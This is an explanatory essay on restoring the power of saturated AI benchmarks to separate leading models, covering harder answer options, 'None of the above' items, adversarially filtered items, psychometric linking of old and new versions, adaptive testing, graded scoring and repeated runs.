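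The extra options explain only part of the drop. If GPT-4o had answered all the easy questions correctly, removing them would lower its score from 88.7% to about 80%. If it also guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, cutting the chance of a lucky guess from a quarter to a tenth would lower the score further, to about 77%. The new questions and the plausibility of the new foils would together account for the remaining four points or so. This rough estimate suggests that plausible foils lowered the score by much less than the full drop.

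The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo grew from 2.2 points to 8.9, far more than chance would produce on 12,000 questions. Some of the growth comes from moving away from the ceiling, since the gap only doubled in log-odds, from 0.20 to 0.41. GPT-4-Turbo had also written the foils. Wang and colleagues found that this gave it no advantage, but the gap would also widen if the foils misled GPT-4-Turbo more than GPT-4o.

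MMLU-Pro lost its extra headroom in less than two years, as the top scores rose slightly above GPT-4o's old score on MMLU. Price Per Token's *MMLU-Pro* (2026), which republishes data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview first on 3 April 2026 with 89.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 89.5% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 89.0%. The first two differ by about 36 of the 12,032 questions. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) adds further plausible options to MMLU-Pro's ten, to study how models' internal states change as a task gets harder rather than to rank the models.

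### "None of the above"

An easier method needs no new foils. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) removes one randomly chosen option from each question and adds "None of the above". If the removed option was the key, "None of the above" becomes the correct answer, which happens a quarter of the time on four-option items.

The method fails on questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers, because removing the best answer makes the second-best correct. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier that found 98.9% of such questions, and they left those questions unchanged. Such questions made up about 20% of MMLU and its variants, and less than 5% of the other benchmarks.

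Across six benchmarks, the average score of 18 open-weight models fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. The smallest drop was 7.3 points, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the largest was 19.7, for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. The order of the models also changed. Qwen2.5-7B went from two points behind the much larger Llama-3.1-70B to 12 points behind. On MMLU and two of its variants, letting the models reason first hardly changed the average drop (5.2 points instead of 5.6), but individual drops ranged from 1.4 to 14.6 points.

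A simple answering habit could produce much of this. A model that never chose "None of the above" would fail every item whose correct answer had been removed, so on four-option items a score of 75% would fall to about 56%. Qwen2.5-7B went from 74.7% to 54.9%. The match is approximate because the benchmarks have different numbers of options, but the new ranking may partly reflect how willing each model is to choose one unusual option. Students can show the same reluctance, according to research that Elhady and colleagues cite.

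Adding "none of the above" to the options removes a hint, because a model whose wrong answer isn't listed may choose that option instead of trying again. But if the correct answer isn't listed either, the model gets credit despite having reached a wrong answer.

The method also can't fix an item with weak foils. If the key is removed from the piano item, a model that used to pick "proud" by eliminating the foils can pick "None of the above" the same way.

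### Foils from models' own mistakes

Another approach is to build foils from wrong answers that models give. *OMNIVCBENCH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 6,077 six-option questions about figures in cell-biology papers. Three models answered each question 12 times without seeing any options. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5, and those graded 2 or lower became candidate foils, with a preference for mistakes that several models shared. A further model rewrote up to five per question to match the correct answer in style, length and detail. Three annotators trained in cell biology then reviewed every item, and 23% of the candidates did not get unanimous approval.

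On a sample of 300 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.3%. Li and colleagues then had three other models write foils directly from the question and the correct answer. With these three sets of foils, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.7%, 93.3% and 95.3%, which is 30 to 38 points higher.

Most of this difference doesn't come from the mined mistakes. The models that wrote foils directly had less information than the original procedure used, so Li and colleagues ran a fairer comparison. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write foils with and without the mined mistakes, each time using the figure, its caption and the surrounding text. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.0% on the foils written with the mined mistakes and 93.7% on those written without them, and Grok 4.6 scored 91.3% and 94.0%. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the released items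 mainly to repeated rewriting, screening and review.

Disputed keys may be another cause. Three more annotators with the same training answered the 300 questions without seeing the key, and they scored 55.3%, 71.3% and 74.7%. The two who scored highest chose the same option on about 249 of the 283 questions that all three answered. Because one of them matched the key on only 214 questions, they must have agreed on an option other than the key at least 35 times. Two experts can make the same mistake, but each of these keys should be rechecked.

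On questions that ask for a hypothesis, a foil that strong models choose may also be a defensible answer, because a figure can support more than one reasonable hypothesis. GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage with directly written foils was 51 to 59 points on these questions, compared with 21 to 32 on the others. All three annotators did worst on the hypothesis questions.

Two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, were 0.3 points apart with the foils that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote without mined mistakes, and nine points apart on the released items. It is unclear whether the wider gap reflects a difference in ability. Eleven models also answered the questions without options, and a model graded their answers. Scores with and without options ranked the 11 models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.96), but among the four commercial models, which were also the strongest, the ordinary correlation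 was only 0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna was last of the four with options and second without them. Four models are too few for a reliable correlation, but the harder foils are meant to separate these models.

### Trained generators

In *D-GEN*, Byun and Choi (2025) wanted to turn free-answer questions into multiple-choice ones without changing how models rank, rather than to make the questions harder. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on almost 100,000 existing multiple-choice questions to write three foils for a given question and answer. An automatic filter rejects duplicates and foils that overlap with the answer.

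They tested the generator by replacing all the foils in MMLU. They ran 21 models on each version, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with five. The 42 sets of results ranked almost identically on the two versions, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and scores on the new version were about five points lower on average.

A correlation that high is easier to get when the models' scores differ greatly, and these ranged from chance level to 80%. Among the eight best models with five worked examples, the rank correlation is 0.93. The new foils lowered those models' scores by seven points on average but did not separate them any better, since the gap between first and eighth was 9.3 points before and 9.2 after.

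When the correct answer is "all of these", the generator sometimes writes foils that contradict the key. The automatic filter doesn't check that foils are incorrect answers, so some of the drop in scores may come from faulty items.

In *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2025) aimed for discrimination. They used records from a South Korean learning platform showing how many students chose each foil in questions on programming, databases and machine learning. They trained a model to predict which of two foils would attract more students, and it was right 67.5% of the time. They then used its predictions to train a foil generator.

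Questions with the generator's foils had a higher discrimination index, which is the pass rate of the better students minus that of the weaker ones. Only 15 students took the test, so the index is very imprecise. A benchmark builder using this method would also need records of which foils strong models choose, because models often don't choose the foils that attract people.

### Items selected to defeat a model

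A builder can also generate many items or foils and keep those that a chosen model gets wrong. Rowan Zellers and colleagues did this for the commonsense benchmark SWAG in 2018 and again, with stronger models as filters, for HellaSwag in 2019. A language model wrote the wrong options for both benchmarks.

Selecting items that one model fails puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models, F and G, each pass 900 of 1,000 items, including 850 that both pass. If the builder keeps only the 100 items that F fails, F scores 0% and G scores 50%. This selection also raises the share of faulty items. If 20 of the 1,000 items have wrong keys and F fails them all, those items go from 2% of the test to 20%.

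In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for both effects in real data. Their filter trains many simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of the items, removes the items that most of them get right, and repeats. They ran it with each of 18 language models on four datasets, then tested all 18 models on the remaining items.

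Filtering with stronger models generally lowered everyone's scores. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give 33%. The scores were so close together that a few items could change a model's rank, and the order depended on which model had done the filtering. Nearly every model dropped several places when it had done the filtering itself, except the weakest models, which already ranked near the bottom.

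Five people had labelled each MNLI item, and stronger filters kept more of the items on which they disagreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. They also looked at ANLI, a similar test whose items people wrote to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on ANLI. There were too few datasets of this kind to draw a firm conclusion.

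Phang and colleagues suggest using several filter models as a possible remedy, since this spreads the disadvantage among them. MMLU-Pro used eight and removed only the items that most of them passed. The eight were also far weaker than the models at the top of the ranking. But extra filters don't fix wrong answer keys, and keeping only items that every filter fails can make the problem worse, because a wrong key is one of the few things that makes all models fail.

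Expert review does address wrong keys. MMLU-Pro's reviewers found 350 wrong answers among the MMLU questions, about 4% of the 8,051 that survived the filter. If the filter removed no questions with wrong answers, the rate in the original set was only 2.5%. Some benchmarks may start with far more faulty items. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid-question rates from 2% on MMLU's mathematics to 42% on GSM8K. The GSM8K figure is far above the 9% from the earlier human review, so reviewers evidently apply different standards.

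A third safeguard is to measure the new items' difficulty with models that took no part in the filtering, since Phang and colleagues advise against using the model that filtered the test. Models trained from the same base model as the filter should not count as independent either, because in Phang and colleagues' experiments filtering disadvantaged a model that shared only its base model with the filter.

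### Evidence of separation

The table shows what evidence there is that each method helps to separate models, besides lowering their scores.

| Method | Drop in scores | Order of models | Item discrimination | Separation of the best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More options (Wang and colleagues) | 16 to 33 points | Not compared | Measured later by others | Gap between two leaders rose from 2 to 9 points |
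| "None of the above" (Elhady and colleagues) | 7 to 20 points | Changed | Not measured | Not tested on leading models |
| Mined mistakes (Li and colleagues) | 30 to 38 points, one model | Matches free answers overall, but not among the top four | Measured for the released items only | Gap between two models rose from 0.3 to 9 points |
| Trained generator (Byun and Choi) | 5 points on average | Almost unchanged | Not measured | Spread of the top eight unchanged |
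| Selection against a model (Phang and colleagues) | Up to about half the score | Unstable | Not measured | Scores squeezed together on two datasets |

MMLU-Pro provides the best evidence on whether longer lists of options help. It shows a wider gap between two leading models, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports higher item–rest correlations for it. But its builders changed the questions as well as the options, and the correlations came from different groups of models, so neither result shows that longer lists help.

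The statistics for OmniVCBench are less encouraging. Across 16 sets of results, its items had an average item–rest correlation of 0.31, and a tenth had correlations below about −0.18. The correlation could not be calculated for another 471 items because every model failed them. Many of the models scored close to chance, which would produce weak correlations even on sound items. There are no such figures for the directly written foils, so we cannot tell whether the harder foils improved discrimination.

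If the revised test ranks the models differently, the change may correct a misleading ranking or introduce a new bias. Only a comparison with other evidence, such as the models' free-form answers to the same questions, can help decide which.

### Checking the revised items

1. Have at least two experts answer every revised item without seeing the key, and ask them to mark any other option they could defend. If both choose the same foil, recheck the key. If they disagree, the item probably needs rewriting. Asking reviewers to approve finished items is a weaker check, as the OmniVCBench annotators' disagreements with approved keys show.

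2. Give several strong models the options without the question. On 20 four-option items, a model that guesses will get 9 or more right only 4% of the time. A higher score than on the old version suggests that the new foils have made the key easier to spot. Length is one possible clue. In one set of directly written foils for OmniVCBench, the correct option was the longest in 57% of items, when chance would give 17%. For questions about an image, also remove only the image. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 34.7% on the OmniVCBench sample without the figures, twice the chance rate.

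3. Run the old and revised versions on models that played no part in writing, mining or filtering the foils, preferably from other developers. Keep the prompt and the position of the key the same, so that only the foils differ. Report any models that did take part separately.

4. Make a table of which options weaker and stronger models chose, and compute item–rest correlations. If the strongest models prefer a foil, send the item back to the experts. The correlations need care when most of the old items are at the ceiling. In the revised 20-item subtest, strong models pass nearly all of the 15 unchanged items, so their scores on the rest of the test hardly vary. A harder test of the same ability, or free answers to the same questions, gives a better standard of comparison.

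5. Repair or remove the faulty items, and repeat the checks on the repaired ones. Fix the final list before running the models that the test is meant to rank. Otherwise a builder who drops items after seeing the results may favour one of those models without intending to. Publish how many items were dropped and why.

6. Judge the revision by how well it separates the models in the comparison set. Count the informative items before and after, and compare the leading models with a paired test. If scores fall but neither result improves, the new foils have not solved the ceiling problem.

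### Linking the old and new versions

A model's score may drop from 20 on the old subtest to 16 on the revised one only because five of the items are now harder. To compare results across the two versions, the builder can keep some old items unchanged and use them to place both versions on one scale, which psychometricians call linking. An item with a new foil can't be used for linking, because the foil changes its difficulty.

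The two versions need linking because each calibration sets its own scale, relative to the models tested. If the item-response model holds in both groups, the two scales differ only by a stretch and a shift:

b* = Ab + B

Here b is an item's difficulty on the new scale and b* is its difficulty on the old one. The constants A and B are unrelated to models A and B. Abilities convert the same way, as θ* = Aθ + B, and discriminations convert as a* = a/A. The product a*(θ* − b*) then equals a(θ − b), so every predicted chance of passing stays the same.

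The simplest way to find the constants uses the means and standard deviations of the shared items' difficulties:

A = (standard deviation on the old scale) / (standard deviation on the new scale)

B = (mean on the old scale) − A × (mean on the new scale)

Under the Rasch model, A is 1 and only the shift B remains. Here is an invented example with four shared items.

| Shared item | Difficulty on the new scale | Difficulty on the old scale |
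|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.12 | 0.89 |

A is 0.89/1.12, or about 0.8, and B is 0.8 − 0.8 × (−0.5), or 1.2. A revised item with a difficulty of 1.6 on the new scale has a difficulty of 0.8 × 1.6 + 1.2, or about 2.5, on the old one. A language model with an ability of 1 on the new scale has an ability of 2 on the old one.

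Real estimates never line up this neatly, and one bad item can badly distort a link based on few items. Suppose item 4 has leaked into the newer models' training data, so its difficulty on the new scale is −1 instead of 1. A becomes 1.26, B becomes 2.06, and the language model whose ability should be 2 gets an estimate of 3.3. Plotting the old difficulties against the new ones helps to find such items, because sound items should lie close to a straight line. With only four points, though, one leaked item can pull the line towards itself.

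Sharing more items also reduces random error in the shift. If each difficulty has a standard error of 0.4 in both calibrations, which is typical for 30 models, the shift's standard error under the Rasch model is about 0.28 with four shared items and 0.15 with 15.

Shared items that every model passes can't link the two scales, however many there are. Without a prior, their difficulties on the new scale have no finite estimate, so the data support only a lower limit on the shift B. Suppose a Rasch item has a difficulty of −1 on the old scale and all 30 models in a new group pass it. If those models all have an ability of 0 on the new scale, the item's most probable difficulty there is −2.4 or −3.5, depending on which of the two earlier priors the builder uses. B would then be 1.4 or 2.5. The choice of prior alone would therefore move the new group by 1.1 units on the old scale, which is more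 than the difference in ability between models A and B.

This is a serious problem for a saturated subtest, because the old items are the natural ones to share and strong models pass nearly all of them. Benchmark builders can remedy it by giving the new version to old models, an option examiners usually lack. Weaker models such as D and E fail some of the unchanged items, which gives those items finite difficulties again. The builder can also calibrate both versions together, with one set of parameters for each shared item, which makes conversion unnecessary. But the new items must include some that the weaker models occasionally pass. If all the new items are far too hard for those models and all the old items are far too easy for the strong ones, the distance between the two groups will still depend mostly on the prior.

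## Regaining separation without new foils

A tester who can't find foils that mislead strong models can instead change which items each model gets, how answers are scored, how many times each item is run, or how many items the test has. Some of these changes don't help when the best models already score 20 out of 20.

### Choosing items to suit the model

In adaptive testing, a program picks each item in light of the model's earlier answers. The items come from a pool that someone has already calibrated on other models. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to medical questions, describes four steps:

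1. Give a first item, chosen at random.
2. Estimate the model's ability from all its answers so far, with a prior that keeps the estimate finite.
3. Calculate the information that each unused item would provide at that ability, and give the most informative one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies, such as a fixed number of items or a small enough standard error.

Suppose a pool has many items at every half unit of difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1.5, and the prior for ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model passes a first item of difficulty 0, and its most probable ability rises to 0.49. The most informative item now has a difficulty of 0.5. The model passes that too, and the estimate rises to 0.87. It then fails an item of difficulty 1, and the estimate drops to 0.60.

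Earlier methods gave every model the same short test. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber et al., 2024) estimated scores on MMLU's 14,000 questions from 100 chosen ones, with an average error of about two percentage points. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris et al., 2024) used the answers of more than 5,000 models to cut six benchmarks from 28,632 items to 739. One of the first steps was to remove items with an average pass rate above 95%.

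Hofmann and colleagues made item selection adaptive in Fluid Benchmarking. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models, then tested versions of six other models saved at different points in training. They compared each model's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another that tests the same skill. The method helped most on very short tests. With ten items, the two ranks differed by an average of 10.1 places under adaptive selection and 20.0 under plain scoring of random items. With 500 items, the average differences were 8.3 places for the adaptive method and 9.1 for plain scoring.

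Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same pattern on their eight safety benchmarks. Across 20 random splits, they calibrated the items on three quarters of the models and used short tests to predict the full scores of the rest. On three benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues saw random selection catch up at about 50 items on another safety benchmark. They suggest that the adaptive method quickly uses up the few highly discriminating items.

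These studies of short tests mostly measure how well a subset reproduces full-benchmark results. That is the wrong target for a saturated subtest. If models A and B both score 20 out of 20, a short test that predicts their full scores perfectly will predict a tie.

Adaptive testing can still delay saturation when the pool contains hard items that the average score hides. Late in OLMo2-7B's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items had stopped rising, while its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept improving. Spagliardi and colleagues also report that ability estimates separate models with nearly perfect scores. On a 1,000-item test, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, and their estimated abilities ran from 1.19 to 6.06. But the raw scores already separate many of these models, and the ability scale widens the gaps without adding evidence. For example, 957 and 999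 passes out of 1,000 differ by far more than chance would explain.

In the original 20-item subtest, all items have the same difficulty and discrimination, so an adaptive program has no basis for choosing among them. In the version with five strong foils, a tester could give model A only the five hard items. A's standard error would be 0.64, compared with 0.60 for all 20 items. This cuts the number of items by three quarters with little loss of precision, but no selection from this pool can bring the standard error below 0.60.

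Calibration also has a limited range. Hofmann and colleagues note that items no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the program can't use difficulty to choose among them for a stronger model. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, tested item selection on stronger models. They chose a tenth of the items in each of seven benchmarks, using only models from the bottom half of the ranking, and then predicted the scores of the top 30%. The error of their best method was nearly six times what it had been when both groups covered the same range, and about three times that of a random selection. They warn that models much better than those used for the selection may pass every chosen item.

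Adaptive tests also make it harder to compare two models directly. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) points out that each model follows a different path through the pool. McNemar's test needs answers to the same items, so it can use only the items given to both models. The tester then has to rely on the estimated item parameters to put the models on one scale.

Selection therefore saves money but can't supply hard items that the pool lacks. Wang and colleagues calibrated items on nine language models and added a search for new items when the existing ones don't cover a model's ability, which amounts to writing a harder test.

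### Credit above the pass mark

Some tasks produce a quantity, such as a program's speed, which the test then reduces to a pass or a fail. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored existing results to find out how much information this loses, in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. Their main case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests that award points. Nearly half of the runs by 145 models beat the median human contestant.

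They first treated the median human's result as a pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten formed a single tier, meaning that none was significantly worse than the leader. They then gave graded credit:

s = log(J / J₀) / log(J₁ / J₀), limited to between 0 and 3

J is the model's result, J₀ is a weak human result and J₁ is the median human result. If J₀ is 100 points and J₁ is 200, a result of 200 scores 1, a result of 400 scores 2, and a result of 800 or more scores 3. All of these would count as passes under the first rule.

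Graded credit split the top ten into three tiers. With only 40 problems, the third tier is uncertain, but at least two tiers appeared in 99.6% of random resamples of the problems. The added separation came entirely from credit above the median human level. When Dong and colleagues gave partial credit below that level and none above it, the top ten tied again.

Raising the pass mark worked less well. A mark at the contest winner's result split the top ten models released after 2025 into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models then scored zero on every problem. A mark chosen to separate the earlier models left the best later ones tied. Like an item's difficulty, a pass mark gives information only about models whose results fall near it. Using six pass marks on each problem, which amounts to a coarse graded score, separated the later models into three tiers and the earlier ones into two.

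Graded credit above the reference level helped much less on other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tiers with pass or fail | Tiers with graded credit | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 2 | 3 | Most runs beat the reference, but the top five stayed close |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software) | 4 | 4 | Partial credit below the reference helped more, giving 5 tiers |
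| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 4 | 3 | Pass or fail already separated the best, and extreme results added noise |

On a fourth benchmark, from the research organisation METR, fewer than 4% of runs beat the reference, so there was hardly any extra performance to credit.

Most tests have no such quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and in none of the 30 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified. They ran four models on 13 of the 18 tasks, and three of the models tied on the number of passes. On one task about optimising investment portfolios, all three passed every run, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. This is good evidence of a difference on that task, but the evidence for an overall ranking was weak because each model had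 only three attempts per task.

A multiple-choice item about desires gives every correct answer the same score, so it can't separate models that all answer it correctly. Partial credit for free-form answers doesn't separate the best models either if they already earn full marks.

Finer scoring also requires a reliable check that answers are correct. Dong and colleagues used results from a stricter set of tests for the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median system's supposedly successful solutions, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across systems. Neighbours on the leaderboard typically differ by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

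Correcting the results reversed the order of eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied. But removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. The correction did shrink the top tier from 23 systems to five. No neighbouring pair became separable, so better tests alone would not rank the leaders one by one. All these figures depend on the stricter tests being correct, but those tests may also contain errors.

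### Requiring success every time

A tester can also run each item several times and count it as passed only if the model succeeds in every run. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives the chance of succeeding in all k runs of one task as pᵏ, where p is the chance of success in a single run and the runs are independent. With eight runs, a chance of 0.99 becomes 0.92 and 0.95 becomes 0.66, so a gap of four percentage points grows to 26.

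This formula applies to each item, not to a benchmark's average. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of tasks on a single run and 44% on all eight runs, whereas raising 0.69 to the eighth power gives only 5%. The average falls much less than that because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly and pass others almost every time.

The stricter rule can separate models with equal ordinary scores. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both passed 29% of the tasks in a single run, but under the stricter rule, over eight runs, GLM-5.2 still passed 16% and Kimi K3 passed none. GLM-5.2 can therefore do some tasks reliably. The models differ in consistency but have the same average performance, so a user with only one attempt at each task would do equally well with either.

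The tester should estimate this consistency from counts of successes. If a model passes an item in nine of ten runs, half of the possible sets of five runs exclude the failure, so the estimated chance of five successes in a row is 0.50. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) uses this method. Raising the observed pass rate to the fifth power gives 0.59, but this shortcut overestimates the chance on average.

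Suppose A and B keep their earlier chances of passing each item in the example subtest, and all runs are independent. If an item counts only when the model passes it eight times, the expected score drops from 19.8 to 18.3 for A and from 19.95 to 19.6 for B. The chance of a perfect score drops from 80% to 17% for A and from 95% to 67% for B.

This gain comes from collecting 160 answers instead of 20, not from the stricter rule. Counting the 160 answers separately would give about 4% more information about A's ability. If A always fails the same item or always passes all 20, the extra runs add no information.

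Repeated runs still help reduce noise on a fixed test. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model choose the same words every time. A gain of two or three points from a single run may therefore be luck.

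But repeats do not widen the sample of items. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty in an average pass rate:

Variance = (V₁ + V₂/N) / M

M is the number of items and N is the number of runs per item. V₁ is the variance across items of the model's true chance of success, and V₂ is the average variance of a single run on one item. More runs per item shrink only the V₂ term, while more items shrink both terms.

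Suppose a model always passes 90% of the items in a large pool and passes each of the others half the time. Its average pass rate is 0.95, V₁ is 0.0225 and V₂ is 0.025.

| Items | Runs per item | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 8 | 160 | 0.036 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.034 |
| 160 | 1 | 160 | 0.017 |

Running the same 20 items eight times takes as many model responses as running 160 items once, but the standard error is twice as large. If the tester wants to know how the model would do on new items, even unlimited runs could not make up for having only 20.

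### How many easy items replace a hard one

Adding items always makes ability estimates more precise, but easy items add very little precision for strong models. The standard error of ability is 1/√I, where I is the total information from the items, so two sets of items with the same information measure a model equally well. For model A, one of the original items, with a difficulty of −1, provides information of 0.0245, while an item with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 2.5 provides 0.490. Matching that one hard item would take 20 easy items, the whole original subtest.

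For B, an easy item provides only 0.0056, so matching the hard item takes 88 easy ones. It takes even more easy items if strong models sometimes fail items they can solve. If every item's pass rate is capped at 0.95, matching one hard item for A takes about 108 easy ones.

A subtest of only easy items would need about 115 items to measure A as precisely as the revised subtest does, and about 457 for B. With McNemar's test, the tester would need roughly 1,500 easy items or 35 hard ones for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between the two models.

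Based on these ratios, a builder who wants to measure a model like A could justify paying up to roughly 20 times as much for a sound item of difficulty 2.5 as for another easy one. This assumes that the harder item measures the same ability. An item that is hard because of obscure vocabulary or a wrong answer key would not be worth the money.

### Which remedy suits a small subtest

Adaptive testing seldom suits a subtest of 20 items. Running all 20 takes little compute, and Spagliardi and colleagues advise running the full benchmark when it has few items, because calibration may not be worth the effort. Adaptive testing makes sense when the subtest can draw on a much larger pool that includes items the best models sometimes fail, and when either each item takes a lot of compute or the tester plans to test many models. The tested models should not be much stronger than the ones used for calibration.

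Graded scoring suits tasks that have a measurable result and on which the best models already exceed the pass mark. The tester should first check that the pass-or-fail test accepts only valid solutions, because an invalid one could otherwise earn a very high grade. Using graded scoring for a multiple-choice subtest usually means replacing the task.

Repeated runs are worthwhile when users need the same task done correctly every time and the models' answers vary between runs. A pilot with a few runs of each item will show whether the answers vary. If the strong models pass all 20 items in every run, the tester should stop repeating runs and spend the rest of the budget on new items.

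Adding more items of the same kind is the right choice when the goal is to measure how rarely a model fails, rather than to find which of two strong models is better. For example, a customer may need to know that a model fails on fewer than 1% of routine questions. Even with a perfect score, it takes 381 items for the lower end of the Wilson interval to reach 0.99. The added items should be new questions, not old ones with the names changed.

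When the best models have mastered the task, the builder should retire the subtest from comparisons between them. To show mastery, the models should not only score perfectly on the old items but also pass new items of the same kind, without answer options if the original test was multiple-choice. If they do, and nobody needs a harder version of the same skill, making the items harder would only measure something else. The old items are still useful for comparing weaker models and for checking whether a new version of a strong model has lost the skill.

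Developers often drop a test well before that point. In a survey of 57 documents published with leading models, Dong and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified last appeared in April 2026, when its top ten systems solved only 76% to 80% of the tasks. Concern about leaked solutions may have been one reason. Such changes make progress hard to follow. Only a third of the results for agents (models that act through tools) could be compared with those of the same developer's previous leading model. Linking the old test to its replacement limits this loss of comparability and may require rerunning only a few old models. When Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an older half and a harder new one, rerunning three models linked the halves almost as accurately as rerunning all the old models.
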